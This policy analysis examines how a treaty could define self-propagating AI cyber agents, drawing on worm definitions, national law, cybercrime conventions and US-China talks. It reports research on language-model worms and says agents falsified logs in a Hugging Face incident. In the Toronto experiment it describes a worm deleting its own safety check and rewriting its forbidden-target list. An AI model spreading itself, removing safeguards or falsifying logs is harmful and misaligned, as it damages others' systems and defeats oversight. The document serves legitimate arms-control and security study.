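# Defining self-propagation for AI cyber agents in treaty language

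## Why a ban on self-propagating cyber agents depends on its definition

A worm is malicious software that spreads itself from one computer to another. It looks for other computers it can reach, gets into one through a flaw or a stolen password, and leaves a running copy there, which begins the same search. The person who released it does not pick the later victims and often cannot call it back. Self-propagation is the general name for this pattern, in which a newly reached computer becomes a source of further spread without the operator attacking each one separately. People often use "self-replication" as a synonym, but it means making a working copy of oneself, whether or not the copy spreads further.

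An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods and stops spreading widely once enough owners have repaired the flaws those methods rely on. A worm that could use a language model might search for a new way into each machine it reached. That possibility is the reason to consider a ban, but the use of a language model also makes the ban hard to write.

### The parts of an AI agent and where they run

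An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act in steps towards a goal. Four of its parts matter to a lawyer. The model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and whoever holds that file can run the model. Some developers publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Others offer a hosted model, keeping the file on their own servers and letting customers send queries over a network. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, while small ones run on a good desktop computer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It is ordinary code, usually small, and almost any computer can run it. The prompt is the text that goes into the model, and it can sit in an e-mail or on a web page. Inference is running a model to get output, and it takes place wherever somebody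 has loaded the weights.

An agent's model, harness and prompt can be in different places. An agent operating on a hacked laptop may have only a small harness there, while the model runs in a data centre in another country and the prompt comes from a server in a third. If the harness installs itself on a second laptop and continues from there, the model has not moved. Whether "the agent" has copied itself then depends on how the terms are defined, so a treaty has to define them in advance.

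Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect a military cyber agent to consist of separate models and programs for gathering information, handling network traffic, deceiving people, finding flaws and writing code, with an operations module that directs the rest. They worry largely because the agents can replicate. Copies can go on working after their owners have lost control of them, whereas a rogue armed vehicle runs out of fuel and ammunition. In 2025 the two knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought the operations module was the weakest part.

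In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters. A ban on self-propagation might not cover an incident like this, because many agents attacking one company is not the same as agents spreading from machine to machine.

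### What the definition has to do

A treaty's definition determines what the parties forbid. Anything the definition leaves out remains lawful under that treaty, and anyone alleging a violation must prove that the conduct meets every element of the definition.

A treaty definition can ban legitimate software, miss real attacks, or make violations hard to prove. A ban on "software that uses AI to spread between computers" would cover a cloud company that uses an AI tool to install updates across ten thousand of its own machines. A ban on "an AI model that copies its own weights to another computer and runs them there without permission" would not cover the company. But it would also miss an attacker who keeps the weights on their own server and spreads only the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, with each copy querying the model over the network. Violations would also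 be hard to prove, because an accuser would have to show that a particular file reached a particular machine, which the attacker may since have wiped.

Experience with other weapons suggests that a ban's definition strongly affects whether it works. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines historical attempts at arms control and finds that feasibility depends on how clear it is what states may do, whether they can comply, whether they can verify compliance, and how many must take part. The paper credits a simple, clear rule for the success of the ban on permanently blinding lasers. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines failed because the practical use of submarines made the rules very hard to follow. The paper also cites legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's finding that a narrow ban with a clear boundary is more likely to work. None of the historical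 cases involved software that its makers can quickly rewrite, so the lesson applies only in part.

Four standards follow for any wording of a ban on self-propagating agents.

- Does it cover the dangerous cases, meaning hostile spread that continues without anyone attacking each machine?
- Does it spare the harmless ones? A clause that puts routine administration or security testing in breach will lose the support of every state with a software industry.
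- Does it allow proof afterwards? The evidence has to be of a kind that an operation leaves behind on machines that investigators can examine.
- Does it survive a change of design? Scharre and Lamberth note that some agreements worked only until the technology changed, and for this one the change might come within months.

The standards conflict. Requiring hostile intent, for example, would exempt the cloud company, but an accuser would then have to prove intent.

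### Eight test cases

The same eight cases serve as the test for every element and every draft clause.

1. A worm spreads by means of exploits (ready-made ways of using a software flaw) that its author built in.
2. A worm carries its own open-weight model and runs it on the machines it reaches.
3. Malware spreads, and each copy queries a hosted model for instructions.
4. A remote model installs a different, smaller model on each machine that it compromises.
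5. An agent starts sub-agents, which are agents that do part of its task, on other people's machines, and those sub-agents start none.
6. An operator's central server moves through a network with help from AI.
7. A prompt containing an instruction to copy itself passes from one AI assistant to another.
8. A penetration test (an attack that the owner has ordered, to find weaknesses) or a cluster manager (software that runs many computers as one) spreads with the owner's consent.

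Case 1 involves no AI, so the drafters of a treaty about AI agents would have to explain why it leaves out the oldest kind of worm. Case 6 may well do more damage than a small worm, but the machines that the intruder has taken over do not go on to take over others by themselves. Case 7 makes it unclear what counts as a "machine", because the thing that spreads is text and the assistants may all run in the same data centre. Case 8 can work exactly like a worm, and then only the owner's consent distinguishes it from one.

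### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Any ban would need the agreement of at least the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which have so far agreed on little wording about AI. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI in mid-2026, and the Geneva dialogue had not survived the change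 of government in Washington.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks. By September, after the Hugging Face attack, AI-directed cyberattacks topped the US list for the next summit, according to anonymous sources cited in TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The reported US idea was for laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information. Six days before that report, the US government had asked the G20 not to write any AI rules.

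The White House fact sheet on that month's summit in Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the incident channel.

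The published wording does not define "incident", and the experts VOA consulted interpret it differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. A worm that entered a thousand computers and damaged none would meet Triolo's threshold but might well not meet Chan's. This vagueness is tolerable for a hotline because an unnecessary call does little harm. A ban needs a more precise definition because finding that someone has violated it is an accusation.

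The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on the dialogue, had promised an exchange of best practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application.

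Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military uses of AI. This was the most specific result of the talks, but VOA reported that none of the written statements released afterward included it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

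Without a text of the agreement, only Bessent's phrasing is available, and it changes within a single interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him first on humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These versions have very different consequences for a worm. An officer releasing one would satisfy the last version, but under the first, each new infection might count as a decision that needs a person. Nobody has said what makes an action major, and none of the three versions applies to criminals. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account mentions software that spreads itself.

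Several people close to the talks have asked for agreement on vocabulary before anything else. Liu Chong of the Chinese think tank CICIR has called for shared risk terms. A Chinese expert cited in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow steps, including dialogue on terminology, partly because one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Triolo said he expected the first talks to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The name of the subject is also unsettled. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English account of the November meeting still uses "artificial intelligence".

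### Arguments for and against an agreement

Some analysts think better wording would be wasted effort. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. They argue that arms control counts objects and caps their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. In one day, the same model might help a lawyer, a protein designer and a fraudster writing deceptive e-mails, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They therefore consider it "almost impossible" to verify an adversary's compliance, and say the secrecy of commercial models makes this harder.

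Their second argument is that courts and domestic law would back a treaty in the United States, while the Chinese leadership would sign, cheat and use the delay to catch up. They cite German breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet compliance record. They put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". They want the United States to act unilaterally by denying China and its partners advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent, and by moving as fast as possible at home.

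The inventory argument is strong against limits on possessing or training models, but weaker against a ban on an act. Self-propagation takes place on victims' computers, where they can look for traces, so nobody needs to inspect a Chinese or American data centre to establish that code passed from one hospital's server to the next. Attributing the act to a state is harder, and there the secrecy that Dodge and Hochberg describe does matter. Scharre and Lamberth similarly think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but see room for rules on specific uses. Export controls do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which are the models in case 2 and quite possibly case 4.

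The objection that states would cheat is harder to answer, and it is stronger if the weapon is militarily useful. Scharre and Lamberth rank a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to restrain it. Dubber and Lazar explain that this value could be high here because a state might want an automated system that retaliates even after an enemy has destroyed its leadership or cut it off from the network. Smaller powers without nuclear weapons might want one most. The risk that a weapon that keeps spreading after release can reach its owner's networks reduces that value. Scharre and Lamberth also find that states have sought limits on indiscriminate or destabilising weapons, and that an agreement can still reduce harm even if some states violate it. They add that agreements on widely available weapons need more signatories, which is a reason to doubt a two-country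 deal on a weapon that a criminal group could assemble from published parts.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the dispute by asking for less. They oppose seeking a binding treaty or even shared norms, and want regular technical exchange instead. They see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model for anything further, with each government declaring a restraint that it favours for its own reasons. Asia Society also expects a process of at least one to two years to produce something other than a single arms-control treaty. Two parallel declarations against self-propagating agents would need no inspectors, but each government would still have to state what it was renouncing. If the two statements described different things, a state that had suffered an attack would have no agreed basis for accusing the other of breaking its word.

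## How computer science and existing law define self-spreading code

Both governments could base their statements on existing definitions. Computer scientists have defined self-spreading programs since the 1980s, and many countries already punish people who release them. The people who wrote these definitions wanted to detect viruses, prosecute hackers or license exports, so a drafter who reuses their wording also takes on limits that made sense only for those purposes.

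The WannaCry attack is a first test for all of these definitions. On 12 May 2017 WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers around the world and demanding a ransom. It entered through a flaw in the way Windows shares files, using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier. Each infected machine searched for others with the same flaw and copied the program onto them. Victims did not have to click on anything, and no operator chose the next computer. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, put the damage at roughly $1 billion. They think a worst-case version could have cost around $100 billion, because an accidental kill switch halted the real one after seven hours. Each copy first tried to reach an unregistered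 web address and went ahead only if it got no answer, so the spread ended when a security researcher registered the address.

WannaCry is an instance of case 1. It used no AI, so it tests only the half of a treaty clause that describes spreading. But a definition of spreading that doesn't cover WannaCry won't work for the harder cases.

### Cohen's virus, and why no program can recognise every virus

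The computer scientist Fred Cohen was demonstrating viruses to a security seminar by November 1983. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect others by altering them to contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". An infected program can infect others in turn, so a virus spreads when people run or share software they already use.

By this definition, WannaCry is not a virus. Cohen called it a common misconception to apply the word to programs that only move through networks, such as an early worm at Xerox, because they do not infect other programs. WannaCry also arrived as a separate program. A lawyer might reply that it did infect another program, because its exploit altered a running part of Windows to get in, but a treaty should not depend on that argument.

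The definition doesn't depend on harm or consent, so it also covers software that few people would want to ban. Cohen describes a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself to the program to unpack it later. He also counts a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

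Cohen then proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has a procedure, D, that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program, P, that begins by running D on P itself.
3. Make P infect other programs if D answers "not a virus", and do nothing if D answers "virus".
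4. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing, so P is not a virus and D was wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs, so P is a virus and D was wrong again.

The proof rules out only a test that is right about every program. Cohen points out that for any particular virus, there is a method that detects it, and that defenders may choose to accept some false alarms and misses. Antivirus companies make this choice.

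The result matters most for a treaty that bans possessing or exporting software *capable* of spreading. Inspectors would then have to judge a program before it had done anything, and a state could always dispute what their tools found. Cohen extends the result to watching a program run, because a compiler copies itself only when given particular inputs, and a trial with other inputs would not show that it can. Testing an agent before release has the same weakness. A ban on the *act* of spreading largely avoids the problem, since investigators need only establish what a program did.

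Programs that rewrite themselves create a second difficulty. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagines a virus with two descendants, each of which runs a supposed test of whether the two are equivalent. If the test finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, so they are the same. So no test can settle in every case whether two programs do the same thing. Investigators can usually link two infections in other ways, such as through network logs or shared fragments of code, but a clause requiring them to prove that the second program is equivalent to the first would sometimes be impossible to satisfy.

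### What counts as a worm

Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, define a worm as software that spreads itself over a network through "security or policy flaws in widely-used services". They distinguish worms from viruses, which infect files that would not otherwise move and so need some user action to spread. They acknowledge that the line is not sharp, because some programs hide in the ordinary traffic between users, who carry them without activating them. They count these programs as worms "for ease of exposition".

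Specialists disagree even more widely. InformIT's *Strategies of Computer Worms*, a textbook chapter, treats worms as a subclass of viruses and reports that members of an association of antivirus researchers do not agree on what counts as a worm. If a treaty banned "AI worms" without defining "worm", every accusation would be open to the same dispute.

The taxonomy is more useful to a treaty drafter than the definition that opens it. Weaver and colleagues classify worms by how they find targets, how they travel, how they start running, what else they do, and who might release them. Each of the first four criteria helps a drafter identify a tempting phrase that would exclude some worms from a treaty's definition.

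| Part of a worm | Varieties in Weaver and colleagues | Wording that would miss some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | Trying network addresses; following a list made before release; querying an outside server; using information on the infected machine; waiting for victims to make contact | "Selects its own targets" misses a worm that works through its author's list |
| Carrier | Sending itself; having the victim's machine fetch it over a second connection; hiding in normal messages | "Transmits itself" may miss a worm whose main part comes from a central site |
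| Activation | A user opens it; a user does something unrelated, such as logging in; a scheduled process runs it; it starts itself | "Without human action" misses worms that need a victim to open an e-mail attachment |
| Payload | Nothing; remote control; relaying spam; flooding a website with traffic | "Damages data" misses worms that only spread |

WannaCry fits all four phrases, but other worms show gaps in them. According to Weaver and colleagues, by far the most common case is a worm with no payload or one that does not work. Yet the 1988 Morris worm and the 2003 Slammer worm caused serious trouble through the load they put on machines and networks. Blaster had each victim's computer connect back to fetch the body of the worm. An AI agent that installs a few lines of code and then downloads the rest would spread in much the same way.

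The taxonomy also leaves open whether a worm's purpose matters. CRClean, which its author never released, was designed to wait for an attack by the worm Code Red II, counterattack the machine it came from, remove Code Red II and install itself instead. Weaver and colleagues list it among the passive worms and label it an "anti-worm". A state might well want to use a similar program to remove a hostile agent, so a treaty clause would have to specify whether it may do so on computers whose owners have not agreed.

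The phrase "widely-used services" in the 2003 definition suits worms of that time, which needed one flaw that many computers shared. Code Red I infected about 360,000 machines in roughly twelve hours, possibly nearly all the machines on the public internet that had the flaw. An agent that looked for a different way into each machine could spread through flaws that each existed in only one organisation's software, so it might not be a worm under a literal reading of the definition.

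### "Self-contained" programs

Under the official American glossaries, a worm must also be a self-contained program. The IADC Lexicon's *Worm* quotes a definition from the US committee that sets security rules for national security systems, in which a worm is a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program". It also quotes a 2007 industrial standard, under which a worm can run independently and can put "a complete working version of itself" on other computers. IEEE's *Worm*, an explainer from the engineers' association, cites the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, for the similar idea that a worm runs independently as a complete program while a virus depends on a carrier. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) describes a worm as a self-replicating, self-contained program that "usually executes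 itself without user intervention".

WannaCry meets every one of these tests, because each copy carried what it needed. The glossaries use "self-contained" to distinguish worms from viruses, meaning only that a worm does not need to live inside another program. In a treaty on AI agents, the word could create a loophole for malware whose copies query a hosted model for instructions (case 3). Because this malware depends on a computer elsewhere, the accused state could argue that no copy was self-contained or complete. That would exempt the design that is easiest to build with today's largest models, which do not fit on an ordinary victim's computer.

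The word "usually" in the NIST guide is a smaller problem. It lets the guide include worms that travel by mass e-mail. This is harmless in the guide, but every element of a treaty definition must always be present. Souppaya and Scarfone found that most malware mixes several types, that malware from infected websites fits none of them neatly, and that defenders now follow largely the same procedure whatever the type. They advise organisations not to spend much time on classification. Classification matters more in a treaty, where it determines whether a state has violated its obligations.

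### GovAI's test: did the attacker have to compromise each system?

Halstead and Righetti's GovAI report has the most useful wording for a drafter. They define a worm as malicious software that can spread between computers on its own, "without requiring the attacker to separately compromise each system", and they include worms that need a victim to open an attachment. Their definition therefore excludes only the attacker's involvement in each new infection, whereas a phrase like "without human action" leaves unclear whose action is meant.

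The definition does not require the program to copy itself, be complete, or run without outside help. It clearly covers WannaCry. On a natural reading, it also covers malware that queries a hosted model, and perhaps even a remote model that installs a smaller, different model on each machine, provided that the attacker does not have to break into each machine separately. Whether it covers Case 6, in which an operator moves through a network with AI help, depends on how much of the work counts as the attacker's own.

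Two words in the definition, "malicious" and "can", would need replacing. "Malicious" brings back the difficulty of proving intent and might not cover an agent that spread by mistake. "Can" defines the code by ability. In Cohen's first experiments, the attacker carried out every infection by hand as a precaution, so the program never spread without him, but Cohen still called it a virus because it was able to spread. Halstead and Righetti also define a worm by ability. That is sensible in a risk assessment, but a ban worded this way would depend on whether a program can spread, which Cohen proved no general procedure can determine. A ban on the act of spreading therefore needs "does" instead of "can".

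The report's damage estimates need care if they are used to support a ban on AI agents, because Halstead and Righetti deliberately studied worms that cannot change their own code after release, as an agent could. They considered AI that helps a person write a worm like WannaCry by finding exploits that work on more than ten million systems, give a high degree of control and need no click from the user. They regard such exploits as the main bottleneck, and estimate that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop them within three months, expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by $1 billion to $10 billion per year. The estimates draw partly on a survey with 17 to 21 respondents in each round and are meant as order-of-magnitude guides. A ban limited to agents that use a model while spreading would not address this danger, because the finished worm need not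 contain any AI.

### National criminal law

Legislators have generally defined harmful software more broadly than computer scientists have. Section 502 of the California Penal Code (2024) punishes anyone who "knowingly introduces any computer contaminant" into a computer. It defines a contaminant as any set of instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information in a computer "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information". It lists viruses and worms that are "self-replicating or self-propagating" only as examples.

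California's definition of a computer contaminant covers WannaCry, but it also covers spyware that stays on one laptop and records what its owner types, because lawmakers wanted to punish unwanted software in general. This breadth has helped the definition last, since it names no technique that could go out of date. *Overview of Recent Changes in California Computer Crime Laws* (DeGroot, 1991) listed the criminalisation of computer contamination among the recent changes, and the definition in the California Legislature's *AB 22* (2009) matches the one in force in 2024.

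Three details of the statute would cause problems in a treaty on AI. First, "designed to" fits a program that someone wrote in order to intrude, but not obviously a general-purpose agent that began to intrude while doing something else, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Second, permission must come from the owner of the *information*. In a penetration test (case 8), the company that orders the attack may own the computers while its customers own much of the data, so the company's permission may not be enough. Third, the California Penal Code exempts acts that are reasonably necessary to a person's work, within the scope of lawful employment. This protects system administrators, but in a treaty it might also protect an intelligence officer whose work was to release the worm.

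American federal law does not define a worm, although it has been used to prosecute someone for releasing one. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the Morris worm, which according to IEEE disabled roughly 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet then. Morris said he had not meant to do damage. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the harm. Congress has since rewritten the statute, but the judgment is still a helpful model for a treaty clause because intent to spread without permission is easier to show than intent to injure.

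China's 1994 State Council regulations on protecting computer information systems define a computer virus as instructions or program code that somebody writes or inserts into a program. The code must also damage a computer's functions or data, affect the computer's use, and be able to replicate itself. WannaCry qualifies, since it copied itself and made data unusable. A worm that reached a million computers and damaged none of them would probably not qualify, and neither would an agent that planted a different program on each machine.

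In 2011 China's highest court and highest prosecuting body widened the test for criminal cases to cover programs that can copy or spread all or part of themselves, or a variant, through networks, storage media or files. This seems to cover a program that rewrites itself at each step, though the program must still damage systems or data. If negotiators began from their own domestic law, the Chinese side would propose a definition based on copying and harm, while an American side that followed California would propose one based on lack of permission. WannaCry meets both definitions, but a harmless worm that spreads without permission meets only the California one.

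### The cybercrime conventions

Neither of the two main international conventions on cybercrime defines a worm. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, defines only four terms: computer system, computer data, service provider and traffic data. Its parties must make it a crime to access a computer without right, to damage or alter data, and to seriously hinder a computer's functioning. They must also criminalise dealing in programs designed or adapted primarily for committing those offences. Releasing a worm such as WannaCry involves several of these crimes, so the drafters did not need the word "worm". The committee of the parties said in a 2013 guidance note that the convention covers new forms of malware because its language is not tied to a particular technology.

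The United Nations convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, defines more terms but follows the same pattern for these offences. Both texts protect authorised security testing, and a ban on self-propagation could copy that protection for case 8.

The cybercrime conventions do not treat spreading as a separate act, so an intruder who breaks into one computer and the author of a worm that breaks into a million commit the same kinds of offence. The conventions also oblige states to prosecute people, but do not forbid a state's own forces to release a worm. The United States is a party to the Budapest Convention and China is not, while China signed the UN convention at the Hanoi ceremony in October 2025 and the United States did not sign there. The two governments therefore do not share any of these texts as a starting point.

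### The Wassenaar control on "intrusion software"

The closest precedent for an international rule on hostile code is an export control that went wrong. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states, including the United States but not China, on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) should need an export licence. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the agreement's control list, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

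The definition covered software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat the protective measures of a computer or phone. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The members exempted debuggers, tools for analysing software, copy-protection programs and software for tracing lost devices.

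The Wassenaar Arrangement's export control applied to systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. The control did not cover the intrusion software itself. Otherwise, a dissident with spyware on her phone might have needed a licence to take the phone abroad.

Security researchers objected that the second half of the definition described how exploits in general work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small exploit to prove the flaw is real and sends it, with an explanation, to the manufacturer, who may be in another country. The control on technology could require a licence to send that explanation. Companies that sell penetration-testing tools had the same worry, because their products must do what an intruder's tools do.

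The dispute peaked after the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. Google objected that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences because its engineers discuss software flaws across borders every day. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty over taking the results out of Japan. After receiving hundreds of mostly hostile comments, the US government dropped the proposal and went back to renegotiate the rule with the other members.

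In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on three main changes. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to those who can fix it or to respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the control on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software. It now covers only software for "command and control" of intrusion software, meaning that an operator directs software on compromised machines. Finally, they exempted programs that do nothing except deliver updates with the consent of the system's owner or administrator. They did not change the definition of intrusion software. The United States brought its own version into force in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

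The repair added purposes and consent to a definition that had described only a technique. A treaty on self-propagating agents will face the same problem, because testers and defenders use the methods of attackers, and it would be better to write exemptions for them before signature than after four years of protest. An export control, however, applies when software changes hands, before anyone has used it, so officials can judge only what it is built to do. Parties to a ban on spreading could also consider whose computers the software entered and whether the owners had agreed.

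WannaCry probably fits the Wassenaar definition, since it altered users' data and made Windows run its instructions. But the definition does not mention spreading, so spyware on a single phone fits it too. The control would also have done little to stop the attack, because the arrangement does not cover software in the public domain and the exploit had been on the internet for a month. North Korea, which the American and British governments blame for WannaCry, is not a member.

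## Code that copies itself, and what counts as "itself"

Cohen's definition of a virus, the American glossaries and China's 1994 regulations all describe software that replicates *itself*. That word was easy to apply to WannaCry, because every infected computer received the same program. An AI agent's model, harness and prompt can be in different places, so a treaty that bans agents from copying themselves has to say which of these parts must match for a new agent to count as a copy.

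Drafters could choose among five tests:

- Identical code: the program files on the new machine are the same, byte for byte, as those on the old one.
- The same harness: the software around the model is the same, whatever else differs.
- The same weights: the same model file directs both instances. A stricter version also requires that file to reach the new machine.
- The same instructions: both instances work from the same prompt.
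- The same function: the new instance can do what the old one did, including spread further.

### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto published the clearest case so far of a worm that uses a language model to spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the worm and released it into a closed test network. One open-weight model from 2025 directed the worm. The researchers did not train the model further, and it was small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

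The network consisted of 33 virtual machines, simulated computers that run as software on physical ones. They imitated a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices, and ran various versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each, either a published software flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. They started a single agent on an attacking machine, told it nothing about the network, and left it alone for seven days. They ran the experiment 15 times.

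Each copy looked for machines it could reach, found a security flaw in one, took control of that machine with administrator rights, and installed and started a new copy there. The new copy then began the same process.

On average the worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts and started a copy on 20.4 of them. Its chains of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs, counting each copying step from the first machine as one generation. Only 44% of attempts to gain control worked, but the worm spread anyway because many copies kept trying the same difficult machines. It was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network.

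These numbers do not predict how far such a worm would get in a real company, because every machine had a planted weakness and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or monitoring software. The paper was also still under peer review when the team released it. But a legal definition needs only an example of the conduct, and in this experiment, machines that the worm had taken over went on to take over others with nobody directing them.

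### Identical code

Identical code is the easiest match to prove, because investigators can compare two files and get a definite answer. WannaCry would pass an identical-code test, but the Toronto worm would fail, partly because its model wrote or adapted the attack for each target. Three of the 33 hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, so attack code for those machines could not have been in the model from the start. The agents read public advisories about those flaws while they were running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

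Comparing the programs that settle on each machine is a better test than comparing the attack code, which is only the means of entry, but it also fails because those programs can change too. Guan and colleagues did not tell their worm to change its own code, but it did so several times. They had included a safety check to stop anyone running the worm outside the laboratory, and on some types of machine the check wrongly blocked new copies from starting. An agent whose copy had failed in this way deleted the check from the copy's source code and started it again, so the program that ran was different from its parent. At other times an agent rewrote the list of machines that the worm was forbidden to attack.

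A clause that required identical code would not cover copies with even these small changes, and a state that wanted to spread an agent lawfully could make them deliberately. Cohen's "possibly evolved copy" and the "variant" in China's 2011 interpretation avoid this problem, but drafters who follow either wording must still specify which program each copy is compared with. If each generation alters a little of the program, the seventh may closely resemble the sixth but hardly resemble the first. A clause that compares each copy with its immediate parent will still cover the whole chain, while one that compares it with the program the operator released may stop covering copies after a few generations.

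### The same harness

The harness test looks only at the software around the model, so it still works when an agent writes new attacks. It suits experiments in which the harness is the part reliably copied, such as Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. There, an agent breaks into a web application, finds login details, and sets up a model server on the captured machine, along with a copy of its own harness and prompt.

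Some attacks, however, don't need to bring a harness, because the victims already have one. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three widely available agent frameworks. They do not name the frameworks because the makers are still fixing the problem. A piece of text spread from an agent on one framework to an agent on another, and then to an agent on a third. The frameworks came from different projects, so the three agents had different harnesses, and the attackers installed none of them.

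The harness test also produces false matches. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets people run a personal AI assistant on their own computer. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 active OpenClaw instances. They all use much the same harness, but almost none is a copy of another in any sense that should matter for a treaty. A matching harness is useful evidence when investigators already know that one machine attacked the other, but it proves very little otherwise.

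### The same weights

Model weights are an attractive way to define "itself" because the file is large and distinctive and the agent cannot work without it. They are also what AI laboratories most fear losing. In October 2026 Anthropic published research on what it calls a weight-based replicator, malware that would carry a model's weights from device to device along with the software needed to run them.

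The strict version of this test would mostly miss the Toronto worm. Only five of the 33 hosts represented computers with a GPU. A copy on any of the other 28 could not run the model, so it would send its queries to copies on captured machines that could. It had the harness, attacked its neighbours and installed further copies, but it never received the weights. A ban on copying weights to other people's computers would cover at most the five GPU hosts.

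Even those five did not run the model during the 15 main runs. The team had 30 GPUs for all the runs, so it put the model on a shared pool outside the test network, and each copy sent its queries back through its chain of parent copies to the first machine. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent administrator access to the GPU hosts and asked it to install a working model server and a copy of itself that used that server. It succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% for ordinary copying, with the model elsewhere. Guan and colleagues have therefore shown each part of the design working, but have not shown a worm that ran for a week entirely on stolen GPUs.

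The looser version requires only that the same model file directs both instances. It would cover the Toronto worm, since every copy queried the same model. It would also treat any two customers' instances of the same commercial model as copies. And it would miss cases in which an agent installs a different model, which experimenters have already produced. Palisade Research had two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, carry out the attack. Neither could copy its own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, a family of open-weight models. Opus succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The new agent had its parent's harness and prompt but a different company's model. In Anthropic's October experiments, too, a large model that stayed on its own server installed a smaller, different one on each of eight simulated devices.

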